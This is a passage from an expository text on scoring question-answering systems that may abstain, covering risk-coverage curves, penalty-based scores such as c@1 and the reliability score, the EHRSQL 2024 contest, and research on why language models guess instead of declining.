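A system can also attempt about the right number of questions but choose the wrong ones. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide in advance whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger system. One model chose to attempt 82.4 percent of the math problems, close to the 81.8 percent it could solve. But only 79.0 percent of its decisions were correct, fewer than the 81.8 percent it would have gotten right by attempting every problem.

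### Few answers at low coverage

The left end of a risk-coverage curve is calculated from very few answers. System C made no errors at 30 percent coverage, but it had answered only three questions. A system with a true error rate of 63 percent would get three in a row right about one time in twenty.

Larger tests have the same problem at low coverage. In a test of 1,000 questions, 5 percent coverage means 50 answers, and even if all 50 are right, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 10 percent, a system needs at least 29 answers without a mistake. Ortiz's risk of 9.4 percent came from about 191 answers, so a plausible range is 6 to 14 percent. A published curve should show error bars, or at least start at a coverage with enough answers to support an estimate.

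### Groups that abstention can harm

A curve for all questions can improve while the results for one type of question get worse. Suppose a system answers 80 questions about single tables, 68 of them correctly, and 20 questions that need a join, 10 of them correctly. If the system raises its threshold, it withholds 30 of the single-table answers, 10 of them wrong, and 5 of the join answers, all of them right. Accuracy on the answers it still delivers rises from 78 to 81.5 percent overall but falls from 50 to 33 percent on joins.

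Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this effect in a program that identifies hair color in celebrity photographs. The program partly relied on gender, which is correlated with hair color in those photographs. In the group where that shortcut worked worst, more confident answers were more likely to be wrong, so the accuracy of the answers it gave fell as the program declined more often.

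On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstention improved accuracy for every group, but unequally. When coverage fell from 100 to 50 percent, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the second worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 points. Average accuracy improved as coverage fell on all five datasets in the study, so it did not reveal this disparity.

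Jones and colleagues also tested a training method that makes accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention. When models trained this way declined more often, their accuracy improved in every group. The method requires a group label for each training example, which a developer may not have. For a database assistant, some groups are easy to label, such as questions with and without joins.

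Another remedy is a separate threshold for each group. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) first chose a single threshold meant to keep a language model's average risk below 10 percent. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, the risk within groups exceeded that limit in up to 47 percent of trials. On one benchmark of science questions, separate thresholds eliminated the observed violations for two of the three models, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 points. They set no separate threshold for groups with fewer than 30 examples, because so few examples give too little evidence that the risk is below the limit.

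## Single scores that charge for wrong answers

A risk-coverage curve shows a system's error rate at every threshold, but a contest needs one number per system to pick a winner. Several scores combine right, wrong and declined answers into one number. Each assigns a value to a wrong answer and to a declined one, and these values can determine the ranking.

### Right minus wrong

The simplest of these scores is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the penalty rule with c = 1, under which A scored 45 and B scored 55.

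In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) use the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones as their main score for language models that answer questions with the help of facts from a knowledge graph. They replaced some of the facts with false ones. In 267 cases, the supplied facts were wrong but the model knew the answer without them. The model was right in 11 to 13 percent of these cases, wrong in about 20 percent, and declined to answer the rest. With AdaCAD, a method that pushes the model toward the supplied facts, it was right about as often but wrong in about 70 percent. Accuracy is nearly the same with and without AdaCAD, but the main score is about −58 with it and −8 without it.

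Right minus wrong treats a missing answer as worth exactly halfway between a right and a wrong one. To see this, let R, W and U be the numbers of right, wrong and unanswered questions out of n. Halving the score and adding a half doesn't change any ranking, and gives

½(R − W)/n + ½ = (R + ½U)/n.

Each unanswered question therefore earns half a point, whichever system left it blank. On this scale, A scores 72.5 percent and B scores 77.5 percent.

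### Credit at the system's own accuracy

Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, consider the half point arbitrary because it ignores how well the system did on the questions it answered. Their alternative is **c@1**, which gives each unanswered question a credit of R/n, the share of all questions that the system answered correctly:

c@1 = (1/n)(R + (R/n)U).

A answered 70 percent of all questions correctly, so it gets 0.7 points for each of its 5 unanswered questions, and its c@1 is (70 + 3.5)/100 = 0.735. B gets 0.6 points for each of its 35 unanswered questions, so its c@1 is (60 + 21)/100 = 0.81.

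They arrived at this credit by considering what would happen with others.

| Credit for an unanswered question | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The score is ordinary accuracy, so declining never helps |
| 1 | A system that answers nothing gets full marks |
| ½ | Strong and weak systems get the same credit |
| The share of delivered answers that are right | One right answer and 99 blanks score 100 percent |
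| The share of delivered answers that are wrong | One wrong answer and 99 blanks score 99 percent |
| The share of all questions answered correctly (c@1) | One right answer and 99 blanks score 2 percent |

The last option gives a system credit for its blanks only if it answers a good share of the questions correctly. But this credit often overestimates how many of the withheld answers would have been right. B withheld 30 answers, of which 10 were right, but c@1 credits them as if 18 had been. Peñas and Rodrigo intend this extra credit, because they want to reward systems that recognize a doubtful answer.

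The credit also affects how freely a system should guess. Answering one more question raises the expected c@1 if the chance of being right is above roughly

(R/n) / (1 + U/n).

The threshold is 67 percent for A, 44 percent for B, and only about 20 percent for a system that answers everything and gets a fifth right. Like global F1, c@1 lets weak systems guess more freely than strong ones, which is hard to justify if a wrong answer does the same harm whichever system gives it. A fixed penalty sets the same threshold for all systems.

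In practice, c@1 separates systems that leave some questions blank from equally accurate systems that answer them wrongly. Peñas and Rodrigo tried it on 44 sets of answers to 500 questions from a 2009 contest, the Cross Language Evaluation Forum. One system had 237 right answers, 156 wrong ones and 107 blanks. Another had 236 right answers, 264 wrong ones and no blanks. Both have an accuracy of 0.47, but the first has a c@1 of 0.58 and the second 0.47.

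They also compared systems on random sets of 250 questions to see how large a gap has to be before a second set is likely to confirm it. The required gap was 0.09 for accuracy and c@1, and 0.17 for right minus wrong. Right minus wrong runs from −1 to 1, a scale twice as long as that of the other two, so separating two systems takes about the same number of questions with any of the three measures.

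In 2002 TREC, an older contest, required systems to answer every question and rank their answers by confidence. It scored them by averaging the accuracy of the top answer, the top two, the top three and so on. This average equals 1 minus the AURC described in the previous section, so system C would have scored 0.811.

### Effective reliability

Some questions have several acceptable answers, which makes "right" and "wrong" too coarse. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, studied questions about photographs, each of which ten people had answered. A system's answer gets full credit if at least four of the ten gave it, and partial credit if one, two or three did. **Effective reliability** is the average of these points over all questions:

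- the credit, if the system answers and at least one person gave the same answer;
- −c, if the system answers and nobody gave that answer;
- 0, if the system declines.

If every answer is either right or wrong, this is the same as the penalty rule, which gives A −180 percent and B 10 percent at c = 10.

For questions about photographs, an answer that one person in ten gave earns 0.3 points, while an answer that nobody gave counts as wrong and loses up to 100 points in the strictest test. Scoring answers this way assumes that an answer with a little support does no harm, which is doubtful in any setting where a wrong answer deserves a penalty of 100.

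Whitehead and colleagues added to each model a small program that predicts how good an answer will be. For each penalty, they chose the threshold that scored best on a separate set of questions. These are the results, in percent, for their most accurate model, CLIP-ViL.

| Penalty c | Score when answering everything | Score with the option to decline | Coverage with that option |
|---|---|---|---|
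| 1 | 47.7 | 55.5 | 79.1 |
| 10 | −153.3 | 25.9 | 39.6 |
| 100 | −2,162.8 | 8.0 | 11.4 |

If CLIP-ViL declined exactly when nobody would have agreed with its answer, it would score 70.0, its ordinary accuracy, at every penalty. At c = 100, it actually lost most of those 70 points because it declined so many questions it could have answered.

The figures also imply that, at c = 100, the model lost 3.3 of the 11.3 points it had earned because of about 35 completely wrong answers to some 106,000 questions. When so few answers can change the score this much, a few bad labels could distort the result. Whitehead and colleagues checked the penalized answers by hand and found that most were wrong, and that correcting the labels on the rest did not change the rankings.

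### Adding questions that have no answer

All of these scores give the same credit for declining whether or not the question has an answer. TrustSQL, by Lee and colleagues, introduced the **reliability score**, which gives full credit for declining an unanswerable question.

| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | −c | −c |
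| Declined | 0 | 1 |

Suppose A and B each receive 20 unanswerable questions on top of the original 100. A answers 15 and declines 5, while B answers 2 and declines 18. A now has 75 right decisions (70 right answers and 5 correct refusals) and 40 mistakes. B has 78 right decisions and 7 mistakes. A scores (75 − 40c)/120 and B scores (78 − 7c)/120.

| Penalty c | A | B | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
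| 0 | 62.5% | 65.0% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 59.2% | 16.7% |
| 10 | −270.8% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

B now leads even without a penalty, because its correct refusals outweigh A's ten extra right answers. At c = 10, however, a program that declines all 120 questions, including the 100 that have answers, scores highest.

These figures count a failed query as no answer. Read literally, the formula deducts c points for any submitted query that does not return the right result, including one that crashes. B's five failed queries would then lower its score at c = 10 to −35 percent. A system can avoid this deduction with an answer gate, which runs each query first and declines to answer if the query fails.

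### The baseline that TrustSQL's systems could not beat

Three of TrustSQL's four datasets cover flights, university courses and hospital records, and the fourth uses questions from Spider. Half of the test questions in each dataset are infeasible, so a system that declines every question scores 50 percent at any penalty. Lee and colleagues used penalties of 0, 10 and N, where N is the number of test questions.

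In 2024 they tested 14 systems built on models that are now several generations old. Only two of the 56 scores at c = 10 are above 50.

The system in which GPT-4o checked both the question and GPT-3.5's query scored 51.4 percent on the flight questions. The published scores imply that it declined all 476 infeasible questions and 430 of the 476 feasible ones. It answered 43 correctly and 3 incorrectly. Another system scored 50.1 percent on Spider by writing one correct query and declining everything else.

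Without the final check, the system for flight questions was much more useful but much less safe. It scored 88.9 percent at c = 0 and −2.5 percent at c = 10.

Lee and colleagues consider any score above zero good enough for deployment, because the benefits then outweigh the harm. Declining every question also meets that standard, and they accept this because it is safer than always writing a query. A better standard is the score from declining every question. A buyer can do that at no cost, so a system is worth having only if it scores higher.

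### The hospital contest of 2024

The same score decided a public contest, which Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*. The questions were based on a poll of more than 200 staff at a South Korean university hospital about what they would ask an AI with access to patient records. The database held the records of 100 patients.

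The test had 934 answerable and 233 unanswerable questions, so a system that declined every question scored 20 percent. Of the 134 templates behind the answerable questions, 34 had not appeared in the training data, so a system could not assume that every unfamiliar question was unanswerable. The organizers also added harder unanswerable questions from TrustSQL, because simple filters could catch most of the original ones.

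More than 100 people applied, and eight teams finished. The official ranking used c = 10. The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores.

| Team | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = N | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.2% | 81.3% | −711.8% | 8 |
| PromptMind | 82.6% | 74.9% | −817.4% | 9 |
| ProbGate | 81.9% | 74.2% | −818.1% | 9 |
| KU-DMIS | 72.1% | 59.2% | −1,427.9% | 15 |
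| AIRI NLP | 68.9% | 44.0% | −2,831.1% | 29 |
| LTRC-IIITH | 66.8% | 43.7% | −2,633.2% | 27 |
| Saama Technologies | 53.2% | 36.1% | −1,946.8% | 20 |
| Project PRIMUS | 14.1% | −713.4% | about −84,900% | 849 |

Seven of the eight teams beat the baseline at c = 10. The winners made 1,029 right decisions and 8 mistakes, and declined 130 questions that had answers. This balance is far more useful than what TrustSQL's best systems had achieved.

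Part of the improvement came from training. The top seven teams all trained models for this task, and the winners also trained on questions that their own model had labeled unanswerable. The organizers caution that training a model on its own guesses about the test questions works well on a fixed benchmark but may not carry over to live use.

Later results are weaker, but the test conditions differed. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, tested five AI agents on questions from the original EHRSQL benchmark. Their strongest agent, built on GPT-4o, scored 8 percent at c = 1 and −302 percent at c = 9, while declining every question scored 3 percent. They did not train the agents on such questions, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores do not show how the best current models would do. A later section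 describes the filter they added to improve the agents' scores.

### How the mix of questions drives the score

If a share m of the questions is unanswerable, the reliability score is

(1 − m) × (score on answerable questions) + m × (score on unanswerable questions).

If the way a system handles each kind of question doesn't depend on the mix, its score changes linearly with m. Pham Van and Tran apply the same reasoning to the share of questions that come with correct facts. A program that declines every question scores m.

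In TrustSQL's tests, a system built on T5, an older Google model, declined whenever it was unsure of any part of its query. On the 934 answerable hospital questions, it got 77.6 percent right and made about 26 mistakes, for a score of 49.8 percent at c = 10. It declined 93 percent of the infeasible questions but scored only about 23 percent on them because it answered the other 7 percent.

| Share of unanswerable questions | T5 system, c = 10 | Declining everything |
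|---|---|---|
| 3% | 49.0% | 3% |
| 20% | 44.5% | 20% |
| 50% (TrustSQL) | 36.6% | 50% |

In TrustSQL, this system scores lower than a baseline that declines every question. With the 2024 contest's mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, it would beat that baseline by more than 24 points. The two tie when about 39 percent of the questions are unanswerable. Of TrustSQL's 56 scores at c = 10, 2 beat the baseline on the full test and 10 beat it on the feasible questions alone.

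Benchmark makers usually choose the share of unanswerable questions. The 3 percent in the agent study came from merging a set that had no unanswerable questions with one that did. In the benchmark behind *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), roughly half of the tasks have no correct SQL, because the right response is to decline or ask for clarification. To learn which figure fits its own staff, a hospital would have to count the unanswerable questions in a log of real requests.

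Contestants can also tune a system to the share of unanswerable questions they expect in the test. The ProbGate team based its threshold for withholding answers on the share in the practice data, which was 20 percent, the same as in the test. In a hospital where such questions are rare, a system with that threshold would probably withhold many good answers.

The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions also affects when a system should answer. If a question has probability ε of being unanswerable, declining it earns ε points on average instead of 0, so the earlier rule for a refusal worth v points applies with v = ε. If ε is 0.2, the threshold for answering rises from 0.50 to 0.60 at c = 1, but only from 0.91 to 0.93 at c = 10. Song and colleagues found that using the exact threshold changed their scores by at most one percentage point.

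Whether a refusal should score as much as a right answer is also debatable. A refusal can be useful, since someone who learns that the hospital does not record shoe sizes can stop looking. But a program that gives the same refusal to every question provides no information to its users, and it still gets a full point for each unanswerable question.

### Who sets the penalty

Whitehead and colleagues say that c should depend on the consequences of a wrong answer where the system is used. Benchmark makers rarely know these, so they pick round numbers. Song and colleagues chose 1, 4 and 9 because these values give break-even confidences of 50, 80 and 90 percent. This makes the penalties easier to interpret, but it doesn't show which one suits a particular ward.

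Some evaluators remove the penalty by setting c = 0. *FastOMOP* (2026), which presents a system for research on patient data, uses this version of the reliability score as a primary measure. *MEDIC* (2024), an evaluation of language models for clinical use, also reports it. Without a penalty, a wrong answer to an answerable question scores no lower than a refusal. *FastOMOP* partly compensates for this by separately measuring how often its system blocks 20 out-of-scope and 20 adversarial questions.

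Systems with the same score at c = 0 can differ greatly in safety. In the M3 tests by Al Attrach and colleagues, the model got 93 percent of the answerable questions right and declined 69 percent of the unanswerable ones. With the contest's mix of questions, it would score 88.2 percent at c = 0, the same as the contest's winners. At c = 10, it would score at most about 26 percent because of the unanswerable questions it failed to decline, while the winners would score 81 percent. The comparison is rough because the samples are small and people judged the M3 responses, but the 55-point gap is wide enough to allow for a large error.

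Evaluators do not have to settle on one penalty. If w is the share of questions on which the system makes a mistake, then

score at c = score at 0 − c × w.

Anyone who knows w and the score at c = 0 can calculate the score for any penalty c. In the 2024 contest, AIRI NLP made 24 more right decisions than LTRC-IIITH but also two more mistakes, so the two teams would tie at c = 12. The organizers set c = 10, which put AIRI NLP in fifth place. A penalty of 15 would have put it in sixth.

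### When the penalty swamps everything else

At c = N, one mistake subtracts as many points as N right decisions add, so no number of right decisions can make up for an extra mistake. The score then ranks systems by their number of mistakes, and right decisions only break ties. A system that declined every question would score higher than all eight teams. Saama Technologies made 183 fewer right decisions than AIRI NLP, but it made 20 mistakes to AIRI NLP's 29, so it rises from seventh place at c = 10 to fifth at c = N.

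Lee, Kweon and colleagues conclude from the negative scores at c = N that the systems are still far from completely reliable. Eight mistakes are too many for some medical uses. But the penalty at c = N grows with the length of the test, so a system with the same error rate scores about twice as far below zero on a test that is twice as long. Such a penalty makes little sense as a measure of harm, because a wrong dose is no more dangerous in a test of 2,000 questions than in one of 1,000.

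Chance also has a large effect when the score depends on so few mistakes. On another set of equally difficult questions, the winners could easily have made anywhere from 4 to 15 mistakes. Their score would then range from about −310 to −1,410 percent at c = N, but only from about 85 to 75 percent at c = 10.

Faulty reference queries make the problem worse. If just 1 percent of the contest's 934 reference queries were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would be marked as making about nine mistakes, one more than the winners made. At c = N, it would score about −800 percent.

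When almost no errors are acceptable, the counts are more informative than the scores. "1,029 right decisions and 8 mistakes in 1,167 questions" contains all the information in the winners' three scores, and a hospital manager can understand it without knowing the formula.

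## Guessing and abstaining in language models that answer from memory

People also ask language models questions directly, and the models answer from what they learned in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

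When a text-to-SQL system can't handle a question, its query sometimes names a column that doesn't exist, and the resulting error keeps a wrong answer from reaching the user. A language model that recalls someone's birthday from memory has no such check. Any fluent reply reaches the user, so almost every question ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. Coverage falls only if the model declines to answer or a developer adds a filter. Because there is no reference query to run, the evaluator has to compare the reply with a stored answer, either by matching the text or by asking another language model.

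### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues give a two-part explanation. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They show that pretraining leads a model to make false statements even if the text contains none.

Their proof uses the model as a classifier. It counts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Suppose the test statements are half true ones and half false ones picked at random, and the classifier gets a share m of them wrong. Then the share of false statements among those the model generates is at least

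2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is a calibration error that pretraining tends to keep small. The factor of 2 arises because only half the statements in the test are false. A false statement that passes as true therefore adds 1/(2|E|) to m, but it adds more than 1/|E| to the model's own error rate, because a statement passes only if the model gives it more than that probability.

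Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't recognize the right date for a person it has never read about, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a second lower bound on the error rate, which is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent wrong.

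This does not explain every invented fact. Models often make up references to books and articles, although most real references appear many times, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*. They suspect that neural networks store such details poorly.

The bounds also don't make wrong answers inevitable in a finished product, since later training could teach the model to decline. The second part of the argument explains why it often doesn't:

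1. A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".
2. Under that rule a guess has some chance of a point and a refusal has none, so guessing always gives the higher expected score.
3. Most of the influential benchmarks use that rule.
4. Developers rely on benchmark scores when they choose training data, methods and models.

Development therefore favors models that guess. The second premise, the break-even rule at c = 0, is hard to dispute. For the third, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards in mid-2025, and nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a guess may still score higher than a refusal.

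The fourth premise has the least evidence behind it, because Kalai and colleagues did not study how developers make their decisions. But there is good evidence that training directly on such grades does harm. In an early phase of their study, Terven and colleagues trained two versions of each of three open models, one with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the other with a reward that penalized mistakes. They tested both versions under a rule with penalties. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Qwen3-14B averaged −0.133 points per question when trained without penalties and +0.034 when trained with them. Training without penalties also led to lower scores for the other two models and on a second set of questions. A developer who only looks at a leaderboard puts much weaker pressure on a model than direct training does.

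### Three outcomes on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, released by OpenAI in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years a certain Mexican politician was vice president. A language model labels each reply right, wrong or not attempted. Developers often quote only the share of right answers, which is not what the benchmark's makers intended, according to Kalai and colleagues. That share doesn't separate wrong answers from questions not attempted, as the results for two older OpenAI models show. The last three rows are calculated from the published percentages.

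| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Not attempted | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Right out of the answers delivered | 43.5% | 21.1% |
| Global F1 | 0.234 | 0.209 |

o4-mini scored almost five points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini ranks first on every other measure in the table that combines right and wrong answers. With a fixed penalty of c per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini leads when c exceeds about 0.08.

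### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Each question includes an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. An equivalent version gives 1 point for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for a mistake.

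If the penalty for a wrong answer is unstated, a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be, because the best level of caution depends on the penalty. When the question states the penalty, the same model can be best at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty stated in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few separate tests for false answers have little influence compared with dozens that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has taken a step in that direction by letting models decline to answer in a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

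In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on SimpleQA with four leading models. The third column is calculated from the scores.

| Model | Right, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score at c = 1, rule not stated | Score at c = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 7 | 14 |

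With no rule stated, Claude Opus 4.5 was last on accuracy but second at c = 1, because it declined about a third of the questions. Stating the rule raised all four scores, but it raised those of GPT-5 and Grok 4 more than Claude's, so Claude was last again. Some of Claude's earlier lead over those two models therefore came from declining more questions by default, which they could match when told to.

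The models also declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the scores alone don't show whether a model misjudged its chances or failed to apply the rule. In either case, changing the grading would not be enough without training that uses it.

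The researchers also tested a way to reduce wrong answers. The model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and declines if they don't. With no rule stated, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28 to 9 percent, but its right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With the rule stated, it raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, though at zero the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

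### Objections and replies

Better search and reasoning will reduce the harm from guessing, because models will have fewer questions left to guess at, but they won't eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues point out that some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, can't be found, and that the usual grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails.

Another objection is that any penalty is arbitrary. They agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, and that this is impractical because the harm varies too much between users. They answer that an arbitrary penalty is still fair if the model is told about it in advance, as students are in an exam that deducts points for wrong answers.

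They concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A model could do well under open rubrics and still misjudge the stakes when someone asks about a drug dose without saying that the answer matters. This seems to be the proposal's most serious limitation. Testing for it requires questions that don't state a scoring rule, each scored with a penalty that suits the question.

Right, wrong and declined are also crude categories. A biography with a single incorrect date counts as wrong, and "I would guess 1990" fits none of the three well. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that three categories are better than two.

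Some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, ask models how confident they are and report the calibration error. This doesn't replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a model that gets every question wrong and states 0 percent confidence each time has a calibration error of zero, even though its users receive only false answers.

### The AA-Omniscience index

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, scores models with a penalty of 1. If C answers out of N are right, W are wrong, P are partly right and D are declined, its three measures are

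accuracy = C / N

net score = 100 · (C − W) / N

hallucination rate = W / (W + P + D).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the number of questions it didn't get right, including those it abstained on. Selective risk divides the same number of wrong answers by the number of answers delivered. In the running example, the hallucination rate is 83 percent for system A (25 of 30) and 12.5 percent for system B (5 of 40).

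According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version of the benchmark has 3,000 questions, and models answer each one once, without tools. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Part of the set is public. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the public and private questions were within 0.2 points of each other, so models probably haven't gained much from memorizing the public ones.

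The ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has a reversal similar to the one between A and B. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the rounded scores.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | 22% |
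| Declined or partly right | about 37% | about 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Fable gives more correct answers than Carbon, but also far more wrong ones. Their scores are equal when each wrong answer loses about half a point, so someone who can easily check each answer might prefer Fable, while almost anyone else would be better off with Carbon.

Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Accuracy hasn't always fallen as scores rose. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which gave no fewer right answers.

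The hallucination rate is a poor measure on its own. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent, though it is too small to hold much knowledge. A model can reach a low rate by declining nearly every question. A model with 98 right answers, 2 wrong ones and no refusals has a rate of 100 percent, because the rate leaves out right answers.

The hallucination rate counts toward the Intelligence Index, the firm's overall ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 percent of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5 percent. That 5 percent is the only part of the index that explicitly rewards declining over answering wrongly, which supports Kalai and colleagues' third premise. It can still be enough to change a ranking, because a fall in the hallucination rate from 92 to 51 percent adds about two points to a model's index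 score. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

The two components can also lower a model's total when it gets one more question right. A model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 refusals out of 100 gets 8.36 points on the index from the two components together. If it then answers one of the ten declined questions correctly, accuracy adds 0.10 points, but the 22 wrong answers are now divided by 31 instead of 32, and the total falls to 8.35. Another right answer always raises the net score.

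### AbstentionBench and questions that should go unanswered

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model should decline only when it doesn't know the answer. AbstentionBench tests whether models decline for other reasons, such as missing information or a false premise. A model could be good at one kind of abstention and bad at the other. For example, a model with perfect recall of prize dates might still supply a year when asked when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, instead of saying that he won only one.

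As with the flawed database questions described earlier, the evaluator also has to report how many sound questions the model declines. A high score on AbstentionBench cannot substitute for a high net score on AA-Omniscience, or vice versa.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers can train a model with a reward that distinguishes correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, as TruthRL does. In October 2026 Terven and colleagues compared this kind of training with a separate program that decides which answers to release.

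Both started from Qwen3-14B. The researchers used the scoring rule given earlier, in which a right answer earns 1 − t and a mistake loses t. They tested two thresholds that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning, 0.65 and 0.85, which are equivalent to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7.

That training used 504 questions, with eight replies sampled each time. Four variants were trained three times each. Two of them used identical prompts with varying thresholds, but the rewards for one followed the threshold stated in the prompt, while the rewards for the other always used 0.75.

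For the other approach, the researchers left the answering model unchanged. They collected four answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained a selector to predict which answers were right. They then adjusted the selector's probabilities using 500 further questions and released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above t. The simplest comparison was a filter that asks the original model whether its answer is true and adjusts the resulting probability in the same way.

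The results for TriviaQA and NQ-Open are averages over both thresholds. Utility is the average number of points per question.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA utility | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Trained, reward follows the threshold | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
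| Trained, reward fixed | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Original model with filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Original model with selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.043 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Declining everything | 0% | none | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and got a smaller share of them wrong, and its utility was higher in all three training runs. A model that answered every question correctly would average 0.25, and even the selector earned only about a sixth of that.

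Of the two trained variants, the one whose reward followed the threshold did better on average but worse in one of the three runs, and the plausible range for the difference is −0.022 to 0.084, which includes zero. The study therefore doesn't rule out teaching a model to decline through reinforcement learning, but it does show that the selector was the better use of limited training time. The selector's three training runs took 1.9 hours in total, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours.

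The grading program accepted only exact matches with a list of answers, so it marked some correct outputs wrong. In a partial check, one person reviewed labels proposed by ChatGPT and found that 40 of 62 outputs marked wrong were right. The sample was not random, so this rate can't be generalized to the whole test. Correcting those labels left the selector ahead on TriviaQA and raised its NQ-Open utility to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it beats declining every question.

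### Whether training makes a model respond to the penalty

Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 triples the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one. The model trained with a reward that varied with the threshold cut its TriviaQA coverage by only 2.0 points, and the model trained with a fixed reward cut its coverage by 2.2. Training with varying penalties therefore did not measurably increase the prompt's small effect. The selector's coverage fell from 41 to 21 percent because a program applies the threshold to a number, so the model doesn't have to interpret the threshold.

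The way the reward works may explain part of this. The training method compares each reply with the others sampled for the same question. If r is a reply's reward, the signal it learns from is

r − (average reward of the other replies).

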